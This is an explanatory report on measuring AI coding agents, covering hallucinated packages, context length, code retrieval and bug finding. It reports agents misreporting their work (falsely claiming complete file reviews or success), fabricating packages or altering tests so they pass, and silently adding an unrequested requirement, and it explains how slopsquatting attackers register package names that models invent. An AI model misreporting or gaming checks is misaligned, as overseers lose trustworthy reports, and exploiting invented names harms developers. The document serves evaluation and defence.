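Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, provided the baseline for later measurements. Their procedure had four steps.

1. **Prompts.** They took popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. They also had a language model write coding tasks based on the descriptions of the most downloaded packages. This gave about 19,200 prompts for each of two languages, Python and JavaScript.
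2. **Sampling.** Sixteen models answered every Python prompt once, and 14 of them also answered every JavaScript prompt, for a total of 576,000 code samples.
3. **Extraction.** They collected the package names in any install commands. They then asked each model twice which packages the task needed, once showing it the code it had written and once showing it only the original prompt.
4. **Comparison.** They checked every name against lists of all packages in PyPI, the Python registry, and npm, the JavaScript one, as they stood on 10 January 2024. A name missing from the list counted as invented.

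Extracting package names is hard because code usually names the module it imports, not the package that contains it. For example, the Python line `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. Install commands give the package name directly, but they appeared in only 7% of the output. Most of the names therefore came from the follow-up questions, so the rate partly measures how well a model answers those questions.

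If, before the list's fixed date, an attacker had published a package under a name that models invent, that name would count as real. Spracklen and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

Spracklen and colleagues report that the models they tested produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 were invented, including 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

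Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 samples. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a package as real only if it already existed when the model named it.

| Model | Invented, per reference | Python only | JavaScript only | Samples with an invented package |
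|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The lowest rate is almost the same as in 2024. The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group. Churilov notes that *Importing Phantoms*, an earlier paper with a partly overlapping set of models, found comparable rates.

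All five models now invent package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. Churilov suggests that Python's mixture of naming styles gives a model more ways to form a plausible but wrong name, but did not test this. The difference in method may also contribute, since Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. Churilov removed the common Python modules whose names differ from their packages, but the rarer ones still count as inventions, which inflates the Python rate by an unknown amount.

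Mistakes in extraction and comparison can affect the measured rate more than the choice of model does. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used old package lists and counted many correct import statements as inventions. Correcting these errors lowered each model's rate by about one percentage point, more than the gap between most pairs of models in the table.

The prompts have an even larger effect. Dasu and colleagues named a nonexistent package in the request itself, for example by asking for code that used it. The 17 open models they tested accepted a fictional npm package 94% of the time, but a misspelled version of a real package only 14% of the time. The five largest models still accepted fictional JavaScript and Rust packages on 85% of prompts. Across all the impossible requests, models hallucinated more often when the request was presented as work on internal documentation (64%)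 than when it was presented as coming from someone learning the language (43%). Two published rates are therefore comparable only if the prompts are the same.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 code samples containing 2,500 package references. Fifty references are invented, and they occur in 40 samples. The rate is 2% per reference (50 of 2,500) and 4% per sample (40 of 1,000). If the errors are independent, a project with 30 references has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of including at least one invented package.

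All three figures describe the same model. The 45% is the least certain, because errors may cluster. If most invented packages occur in projects that use obscure packages, the risk for an ordinary project is much lower than 45%, and for an unusual one it may be higher. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found signs of clustering. For most of the model set-ups it tested, the rate across all packages was higher than the average rate per prompt, which indicates that prompts with long lists of packages also produced more errors per package.

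The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In Churilov's results, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per reference and the lowest per sample. It returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and an empty answer can't contain an invented package. A rate per sample therefore makes a model look better when it fails to answer, unless the evaluator also reports how often that happened.

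### Why repeated names are a security risk

Attackers can predict which invented package names to use only if models repeat them. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%.

An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which invented package names recur, and publish malicious packages under those names. A developer or agent that follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces this attack's name, slopsquatting, to a conversation in April 2025, although researchers had described the attack in 2023.

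Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. A malicious package under one of these names could therefore reach users of several companies' models. Attackers can't use every name, though. For example, four of the JavaScript names are in a group reserved for one organisation.

Of 2,282 invented names, people registered only 25 as real packages within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers may have reserved some of the others to protect users. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

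Suppose 2% of package references are invented and someone has registered 1% of the invented names. If a harness refuses to install unregistered packages, the share of references that are invented and still get through would fall from 2% to 0.02%. For a project with 30 references, the chance that at least one invented package gets through would fall from about 45% to 0.6%.

But any invented name that passes the lookup is one someone has published, deliberately or accidentally, and the lookup can't tell whether its code is safe. Attackers would prefer the names models repeat most often, so the real exposure could be higher than 0.02%. Stopping those packages takes a further check, such as allowing only packages a person has approved. The useful security measure is then how often an invented name gets through all the checks.

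The harness can also prevent the model from inventing an answer by searching for the right one first. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested the coding assistant Cursor with the model Gemini 3 Flash on requests about one public repository. An older version of Cursor rarely searched for the repository's address and invented it in 65–75% of runs. A newer version searched in 95% of runs and invented the address in 5.6% when asked to download the repository. When asked only to print the download command, it searched in 10% of runs and invented the address in 90%. The exact rates are unreliable because the test used one repository and about 20 runs per condition, but the model was the same throughout, so a change of model can't explain the differences.

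### Invented functions and real ones used wrongly

A model can name a real package and still invent a function inside it. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, catalogued the public functions in 29 versions of three popular Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They could then look up each function a model named and sort the errors automatically:

- an invented function has never existed in any version they catalogued
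- an outdated or premature one exists, but not in the version the project uses
- a wrong choice exists in the right version but does a different job

Most of the errors were wrong choices, which a check for existence misses. Telling the model which version to use made no measurable difference, while giving it the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10–20 percentage points. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5–10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on those that had stayed the same.

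The models in this test had no tools. An agent could have read the documentation, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that agents do so only when they detect a gap in their knowledge, and a familiar function that still runs doesn't reveal one.

Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, can catch some invented functions. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly older models and found nonexistent library features in 8.1–40% of their answers. Static analysis detected 14–85% of these, depending on the model and the set of problems. Using another language model to judge the code also produces errors. In *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), half of the cases that such a judge flagged in one model's patches were valid uses of real functions.

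### What agents invent when they can run code

Running the code exposes many inventions immediately. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing issues in Python projects. It counted the actions that relied on something that did not exist, such as a missing file or function, or that broke the rules of the agent's own tools. Such actions occurred in 43.9% of runs but made up only about 8% of all actions.

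The 43.9% rate comes from an existing public collection of runs, and four-fifths of those selected had failed, so it is not typical of today's agents. The rate was 46.6% in failed runs and 32.3% in successful ones, so many agents recovered. Where Shan and colleagues could trace a recovery, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. Guessing a file's location may also be a reasonable way to explore an unfamiliar project, if the agent corrects itself.

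An agent with tools can also write a fake package itself. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects that needed a package they had no permission to download. An agent could make the tests pass only by changing them or by writing a replacement for the package. One of the two harnesses in the study, SetupX, reported success even when the tests had passed because of a fabricated package. The code then runs, and a person has to notice that the package is fake.

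Few studies measure how often current agents invent functions in their finished code. There is more evidence on false statements in the agents' reports of their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. The paper found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

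That figure covers much more than invented test results. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 6% misreported the outcome of a check. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed, and the agent told the user the plugin should start normally. When the user tried it in the real program, the plugin hung.

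Claims about which files an agent has read are easier to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files small enough to fit in the context window. The test was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent saw one line unique to it. Even so, the agents opened every file in only 32% of 1,140 runs. They falsely claimed a complete review in 36% of all runs, or 53% of the incomplete ones.

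| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention a gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |

Grok 4.6 looks best if the evaluator counts only false claims, but it failed to mention the gap in more than half of its runs. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

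False reports may be less common on short jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups with one-line instructions in small repositories where a shortcut could look like a finished job. Most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though each had only 12 runs.

The trend over time is also unclear. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found that problems overall had become less frequent, while inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those that remained. Inaccurate reports could therefore have become either more or less common.

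An agent may be more trustworthy when it admits it hasn't finished than when it claims success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports admitting partial completion or failure did so. The numbers are small, but a reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the reports of complete success.

### What a falling rate shows

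If a model's rate of invented packages falls when the prompts and extraction method stay the same, and each package is checked against the registry as it stood at the time of the answer, the model has become better at naming real packages. This helps anyone who copies code from a chat window or runs an agent without registry checks.

The rate at which models invent packages is a poor guide to whether an agent can work alone. The lowest rate barely changed between Spracklen and colleagues' test (3.59%) and Churilov's (3.63%), even though models became far better at repairing software in that time.

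Shan and colleagues added a check to SWE-agent that warned the agent about missing files, modules and functions before each action. On 79 tasks where invented references had occurred, the check reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, so invented references were not the main reason it failed on these tasks.

An agent can also reach a near-zero hallucination rate by using only the best-known packages or relying on a harness that blocks every unregistered name. It could still choose a function that exists but is wrong for the task.

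They also would not stop an agent from inventing a requirement. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that decides to discard duplicate refund requests without telling anyone, although nobody asked it to. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), an early study that classified hallucinations by hand, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were particularly common. Code can have such a conflict even when every package, function and file it uses is real, and an automatic count would then give it a hallucination rate of zero.

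## Measuring how much of a codebase a model can use

The small hotel's booking system might have 20,000 lines of code. At about 10 tokens a line, that is 200,000 tokens, which fits easily in a leading model's context window. A hotel chain's system with 300,000 lines would be 3 million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page lists a window of one million tokens for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. At most a third of the chain's code would fit at once, and in practice less, because the window also has to hold the instructions and the conversation so far.

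Claims about how much code an agent can handle may refer to any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The most text the model accepts at once | Read the provider's specification |
| Effective context length | The longest input at which the model still performs close to its level on short inputs | Give it similar tasks at increasing input lengths |
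| Gathered context | The code the agent opens while working on a task | Compare it with the code the task needed |
| Retained context | What the agent still uses correctly late in a long session | Set late tasks that depend on early information |

Providers advertise the first. The other three depend on the task, and the last two also depend on the harness.

### From planted sentences to broken code

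The best-known test of how well models handle long inputs is Needle in a Haystack, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. nrehiew's *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* gives an example from a related test, in which a sentence stating a "special magic number" is hidden in the middle of an essay about start-up companies. The model only has to find the words of the question in the text and copy what follows. Many models score almost perfectly, but a programmer searching a codebase seldom knows in advance which words to look for.

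A harder version, NoLiMa, removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. For example, the hidden sentence places a character next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is who has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks like these, changing only the amount of surrounding text. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less alike. Adding one sentence that almost answered the question made results worse, and adding four made them worse still. Codebases are full of code that almost matches what a model is looking for. The hotel's codebase, for example, may contain an old, unused departure-date function beside the one that needs fixing. Chroma builds retrieval tools, so it has a commercial interest in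 showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code so that others can repeat the tests.

Tests on code can also check whether a model understands how the parts fit together, such as which functions rely on the departure date and what each does with it. Jarmak describes one such benchmark, LONGCODEU, which gave nine models eight kinds of task in 2025. Performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the models had context windows of 128,000 to one million tokens. The models were weakest at understanding relationships between pieces of code.

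The most demanding benchmarks require the model to repair code. For LongCodeEdit, nrehiew took working Python functions and put two small faults into one of them, such as changing `<` to `<=`. The model receives that function among many working ones, followed by tests for all of them, and has to find and fix the broken one. A harder version leaves out the tests, and models scored only 60–70% on it even with 8,000 tokens of input. The scores for finding the broken function were similar to the scores for fixing it, so most failures came from picking the wrong function.

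nrehiew argues that both stages of a good test, finding the relevant text and then doing something with it, should be hard. The score on short inputs gives a quick check of the second stage. If models already score above 95% at 8,000 tokens, as several do on one of OpenAI's long-input tests, the task itself is easy and the benchmark mostly measures search.

### Choosing a threshold

Jarmak defines effective context length as the longest input at which a model still meets a stated reliability threshold on a specified workload. Suppose a model repairs the following share of faults at each input length.

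| Input length (tokens) | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 80% | 78% | 73% | 60% | 41% |

If the threshold is 90% of the score on the shortest input, the model has to repair at least 72% of the faults. It does so up to 128,000 tokens, so that is its effective context length. A threshold of 95% would require it to repair 76% and would cut the effective length to 64,000 tokens, so an effective context length is hard to interpret without its threshold.

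Chance can also change the result. With 100 tasks at each length, the margin of error on the 73% is nearly 9 points either way, so a second set of tasks could easily put the model below 72%. LongCodeEdit used only 20 samples per length, which gives a margin of about 18 points for a score of 80%, so its results for 2025 models are rough. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at 128,000 tokens, the longest input tested, and Grok 4 at 16,000–32,000.

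### The same model can have two effective lengths

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on inputs of up to a million tokens. One part asks multiple-choice questions about a whole repository, based on real discussions between its users and programmers. About 64% of the questions in an early version needed only general programming knowledge, so the team removed those that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code.

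In the other part, LongSWE-Bench, the model must fix a bug. It receives the issue, the files that the real fix changed, and enough randomly chosen files from the same repository to reach the target length. It has no tools and one attempt. The table gives results for four of the models, and its last column applies the 90% threshold to the published scores.

| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M | Effective length |
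|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – | 32K |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% | 256K |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – | 32K |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1M |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on repairs fell from 29% to 3%, but its score on the multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 65.5% with 32K tokens to 66.6% with 256K. By the same threshold, its effective length was 32K for repairing code and at least 256K for answering questions about it. A provider that reports only question answering could truthfully state an effective length eight times the one that matters to a team that wants bugs fixed.

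GPT-4.1 has the longest effective length in the table because it scored equally badly at every length. The threshold is relative to the model's own short-input score, so a model that does badly on short inputs can still pass it on long ones. An evaluator should therefore also set a minimum score, such as 50%. With that minimum, none of the four models would have had an effective length for this kind of repair.

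Part of the decline may come from the tasks, because the issues at each length come from a different group of repositories, and the issues with the longest inputs could be harder to fix. Chance is less likely to explain the fall from 29% to 3%, with 100 issues at each length, though it could account for the first drop, from 29% to 19%.

### Agents that never needed a long input

An agent with tools searches for the code it needs instead of receiving it in one block. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with single-shot repair on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

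In a minimal agent harness, GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of the issues, DeepSeek R1-0528 about 30% and Qwen3-32B about 15%. Whole runs generally stayed under 20,000 tokens. DeepSeek's successful runs averaged about 8,500 tokens and its failed ones 15,600. Agents also work longer on problems they can't solve, so this difference doesn't show that length caused the failures.

For the single-shot test, Raju and colleagues put all the files that needed changing into an input of 64,000 tokens and asked for a patch. GPT-5-nano solved none of the tasks and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7%. Many patches had wrong line numbers or targeted files that did not exist.

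GPT-5-nano was the only model in both tests. It scored 31% in the first and zero in the second, even though it didn't have to search the codebase in the second. But it also had no tools in the second test. An agent can edit a file with a command and try again if the edit fails, while a single-shot model has to write a correctly formatted patch without seeing whether it works. Raju and colleagues did not compare the long inputs with short ones under the same single-shot conditions, so the drop combines the effects of length and missing tools. GPT-4.1's score of 1% at the shortest length in LongSWE-Bench also suggests that models can fail at single-shot repair for reasons other than length.

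All of these are small or older models. The 20,000-token figure comes from their work on fairly small repairs, and agents on larger jobs now use far more.

### Long inputs and the strongest models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, to test long-context coding. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests, and it removed the six-hour time limit. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Some of Fable 5.1's runs filled the one-million-token context window.

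The models of 2025 could not have done work of this length, but the ProgramBench score doesn't give an effective context length. Anthropic reports one average for runs of all lengths, which doesn't show whether the longest runs went worse. The agent also starts without any source code, so its context window contains mostly code it has written and the output of programs it has run. This makes ProgramBench a better test of retaining information than of reading somebody else's codebase.

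Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 used a different test, GraphWalks, which fills the input with a network of meaningless codes. The model must follow the connections outward from a starting point and list the codes it reaches. The score combines the share of correct codes that the model listed with the share of its listed codes that were correct. According to Agentpedia, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. If the shorter input is the baseline, a 90% threshold requires Mythos 5 to score 82.0, so it falls just short at one million tokens.

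Following connections in GraphWalks resembles tracing function calls in code, though real code has meaningful names that help. Chroma notes that longer GraphWalks inputs also contain larger networks, which makes the problem harder in itself. The decline from 91.1 to 79.4 therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

A team that wants an effective length for its own code has to measure it. Jarmak recommends using a fixed version of the repository and identifying the code the task requires, then testing several input sizes around those the team expects in practice. The task stays the same while the amount of other code changes. Each size needs repeated runs, because a single run can't separate the effect of length from ordinary variation.

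### What agents find when they search

When an agent chooses its own input, the quality of its search matters more than the size of its context window. Search quality can be measured by recall, the share of the needed code that the agent found, and precision, the share of the code it collected that was needed. If a repair depends on 100 lines and the agent collects 200, including 60 of those 100, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%.

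Someone first has to decide which lines a repair depends on. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced programmers started from the real fix for each of 1,136 issues and traced the functions, classes and data it relied on. GPT-5 then tried to solve the issue using only that code. If one of its patches passed the tests, a second programmer removed anything unnecessary. If none did, other programmers traced the code again. A different correct fix might have relied on different code, so the team took 82 tasks with two valid patches and compared the code each patch needed. The two sets overlapped by 95% on average.

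Four models then worked in the same minimal harness on 500 of the tasks.

| Model | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 61% | 30% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 59% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Devstral 2 | 66% | 40% | 49% | 40% |

Of the four models, the two that found more of the needed lines also fixed more issues, but this sample is too small to establish a rule. The relationship disappeared when *ContextBench* ran GPT-5 in different harnesses. Agentless had the best balance of line recall and precision but fixed the fewest issues (45%). Prometheus fixed the most (51%) despite having the lowest precision. Retrieval scores can help explain why an agent failed, but its finished work still has to be tested.

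The SWE-Explore benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, tests how well agents find the code relevant to a bug, without having them fix it. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, an agent receives a bug description and returns a list of code ranked by relevance. The reference list for comparison comes from successful repairs by strong models. For each of 848 problems, Zhang and colleagues had at least two such repair runs, recorded what the models had read, gave weight to passages that several runs shared, and reviewed the result by hand.

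Agents such as Claude Code and Codex usually found the right file, but the lines they listed included only 14–19% of the relevant ones. Changing the model helped little, and the general-purpose agents had nearly identical scores. CoSIL, a research system that follows the connections between parts of the code, found many more of the relevant lines.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it different shares of the important code and asked for a repair. On the easier problems, most repairs failed when the model saw less than half of that code, and success rose sharply as the share increased from 50% to 75%. Agents solve many similar problems, even though they could find only 14–19% of the lines and, judging by this test, should fail almost every time. This is probably because their list of lines is only a first guess, and an agent doing the full job can see a test fail,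 go back and read more. The 14–19% measures how well an agent locates code before it starts work, and understates how much it will have read by the end.

Extra code did little harm in this experiment once the important parts were included. This seems to conflict with Chroma's results, but Chroma's most harmful additions were written to resemble the right answer, while Zhang and colleagues added code from outside the important regions. Reading too much code may therefore be fairly safe in a tidy project but riskier in one with several old versions of the same function.

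In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), agents opened none of the files they needed in 27–35% of 287 searches based on real programming work, such as finding the code behind an error message. *Rivet* (2026) also describes cases in which the selected code appears relevant but lacks what the agent needs to fit its change into the project.

Public benchmarks probably make finding the relevant code look easier than it will be in a company's private codebase. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrote the repositories in SWE-bench Verified to look different but behave the same. Success rates fell by 6.0–14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The agents also took more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went on exploring the project and locating code. Agents seem to navigate public projects such as Django partly because they have seen the code before, an advantage they won't have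 with private code.

### What lasts through a long session

An agent may read the right code and later fail to use it. *ContextBench* measured how much context agents retrieved during a run but left out of the final set for their patch. GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20 (lower is better), while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 both scored about 0.43. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 also fixed the fewest issues.

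When a session exceeds the context window, the harness has to drop or summarise earlier material. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens and using its own notes to improve its work. This is a company's description of its own product, but it implies that an agent's notes can matter as much as the contents of its context window.

*SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests how much saved information helps agents on 376 tasks, each related to an earlier one. Agents solved the most tasks when they received a short summary of the correct earlier task. When they had to choose from past records themselves, the gains were often small. Irrelevant records could make the results worse, so a larger store of notes can do harm unless the agent picks the right ones.

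An evaluator can test retention directly. Suppose the hotel's programmer says at the start of a session that all times are in the hotel's local time zone. After 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens of other work, the evaluator gives the agent a small task that depends on that rule, and gives the same task to a fresh agent that has just read the rule. If the fresh agent gets it right in 95% of runs and the agent late in its session in 70%, the long session has lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points. Repeating the test with the rule saved in a project file would show whether notes restore the success rate.

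### Is a large window a sign of readiness?

Window size alone is a poor measure of readiness. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of one million tokens in early 2024, the same as Claude Fable 5.2 today, but it solved at most 6% of the repairs at any length in LongSWE-Bench. Llama 4 Scout solved none, although Chroma lists windows of up to 10 million tokens for its model family.

Many repairs also require reading only a little code. The 1,136 tasks in *ContextBench* each require an average of about 460 lines from four files, or about 4,600 tokens at 10 tokens a line, even though the benchmark favours difficult tasks with scattered edits. A 32,000-token window could therefore be enough for an agent that finds those lines. A larger window may help if the agent can't find them, but only if the whole project fits and the model can still reason well at that length.

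The argument for large windows is that some changes affect many parts of a system at once. Suppose the hotel chain decides to rent rooms by the hour. Prices, invoices, cleaning schedules and tourist taxes may all assume that a stay lasts a whole number of nights. A search will find the code that calls a shared function, but the cleaning schedule may just add one day to the arrival date and contain no word that someone would search for. Edits that are each correct on their own can also conflict, for instance if prices round a stay up to the next hour and invoices round it down.

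There is little evidence on changes of this size because most benchmarks use individual issues with modest fixes. LONGCODEU found that relationships between pieces of code were the hardest thing for models to understand. *Agent Retrieval Bench* includes a task of identifying which other files a change will affect, but its figure of 27–35% for failed searches does not cover that task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such migrations can touch a whole codebase, but engineers took part, and the report doesn't separate the effect of the context window from the effects of searching, testing and note-taking.

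Tools can do some of the work of considering everything together. If the programmer replaces the number of nights with a new kind of value, a compiler for a strictly typed language will flag every place that still uses the old one. An agent with a small context window can then fix them one at a time. The compiler won't flag the cleaning schedule, which never used the shared value.

A team can test how well an agent finds the relevant files in its codebase by having it redo changes the team has already finished. The agent should open at least the files altered in the original pull request, and it will often need to read others to understand the change. Suppose it opens every altered file in 95% of changes that touched one or two files, but in only 55% of those that touched more than ten. The team could then let it work alone on small repairs sooner than on changes that span many files, provided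 its patches are also correct.

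## Measuring whether an agent can find and fix faults

A guest rings the small hotel to ask why her confirmation gives a departure date of 33 January. To remove the fault, somebody has to notice it, reproduce it, find the code responsible, explain why that code goes wrong, repair it, and check that the repair has broken nothing else. The guest has already noticed the fault, and her booking gives the agent an easy way to reproduce it. Most benchmarks provide similar help. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, every task starts from a report or request that a person wrote.

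Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 bug reports and records how far it gets with each.

| Stage | Bugs that reach it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 100 | – |
| Reproduced | 90 | 90% |
| Located | 75 | 83% |
| Patched so that the visible tests pass | 60 | 80% |
| Truly fixed | 48 | 80% |

The agent fixed 48 of the 100 bugs, an end-to-end success rate of 48%. The rate is 64% if only the 75 bugs that the agent located are counted, and 60% if every patch that passed the visible tests counts as a fix. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which bugs were counted and how a fix was defined. Of the 60 patches that passed the visible tests, 12 (a fifth) were false passes, meaning that they didn't fix the bug.

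The counts also show where an improvement would help most. If the agent located all 90 bugs it reproduced, and its later success rates stayed the same, it would fix about 58.

This exercise doesn't test whether an agent can notice a fault or explain it. The evaluator supplied the reports, and an agent can find a working patch by chance without understanding the fault. To score explanations, the evaluator can have the agent state the cause before it edits anything, and a programmer can compare that answer with the real cause.

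### Finding faults that nobody has reported

Agents fix very few bugs without a bug report. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives an agent a codebase containing many bugs and no information about what or where they are. The best of seven models fixed 4.7% of 4,068 bugs, and the models generally had more trouble finding bugs than fixing them.

*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the search easier by listing the files to inspect, which always contain at least one known bug. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent still fixed the known bugs in only 20.0% of tasks. *Active-SWE* scores finding a bug separately from fixing it. It measures finding by comparing the places the agent edited with the places the real fix changed. An agent may edit other places because it has found a different, genuine bug, so it must also write tests,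 which should fail on the old code and pass on the patched code.

Some faults are hard to find because the code usually works. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) collected 173 faulty programs that language models had written for programming-contest problems. Each passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They asked twelve models to write tests that exposed the faults.

A three-night stay from 10 January is a valid input for the hotel's date calculation, but it doesn't expose the fault because the program gets that date right. A three-night stay from 30 January does expose it, provided the test also specifies 2 February as the correct answer.

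| What the model had to produce | Average success |
|---|---|
| A valid input | 86.4% |
| A valid input that makes the program go wrong | 63.8% |
| That input and the right answer | 61.3% |
| The same, without knowing beforehand that the program was faulty | 49.9% |

The main difficulty was thinking of an input that would expose the fault. On the hardest version, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a small open model.

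Poor tests can make repairs worse. On average, models fixed 47.6% of the programs when they knew only that a fault existed, but 41.6% when they first wrote their own test to guide the repair. A test with the wrong expected answer can lead a model to change correct code. Even good tests helped little. In the cases where the models had written a good test, they fixed 64.2% of the programs, compared with 63.9% when they had no test.

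The programs were short and self-contained, and *VIBEPASS* treats the task as pure reasoning. An agent that can run the code could try thousands of inputs, but it would still have to recognise which outputs were wrong.

### False alarms

An agent that looks for bugs unprompted also reports some that don't exist, and someone has to check every report. SM-100, a 2025 benchmark from the start-up Bismuth, showed how much checking this could require. It contains 100 clear-cut bugs from 84 public repositories, such as logical errors that can crash a system or lose data. The agents received groups of related files that included the faulty ones.

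ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents for Software Bug Detection and Maintenance Tasks* (2025) reports that Bismuth's own agent found 10 of the bugs and the next best found seven. Of the reports each agent submitted, 45% were valid for Codex, 25% for Bismuth and 16% for Claude Code. Three other agents, including Devin and Cursor, each submitted 900–1,300 reports, of which 3–10% were valid. One agent filed 70 reports about a single issue.

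If an agent submits 1,000 bug reports, 5% of them are valid, and each takes ten minutes to check, a programmer will spend about 167 hours finding 50 real bugs. That is more than three hours per bug, not including the time to fix it.

Bismuth uses "true positive rate" to mean valid reports divided by all reports (AI Engineer, *Who catches the bugs your coding agent misses?*, 2025). Statisticians call this precision, and use "true positive rate" for the share of real bugs that the agent finds. Codex's rate of 45% therefore means that 45% of its reports were valid, not that it found 45% of the bugs.

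*Agents reported thousands of bugs, how many were real?* (Butler and Gregory, 2025) also describes a basic agent whose reports were wrong 97% of the time. Butler and Gregory founded Bismuth, which sells the coding agent that found the most bugs on their benchmark, and this is a reason to test the benchmarked agents independently. The models behind those agents are also now well over a year old.

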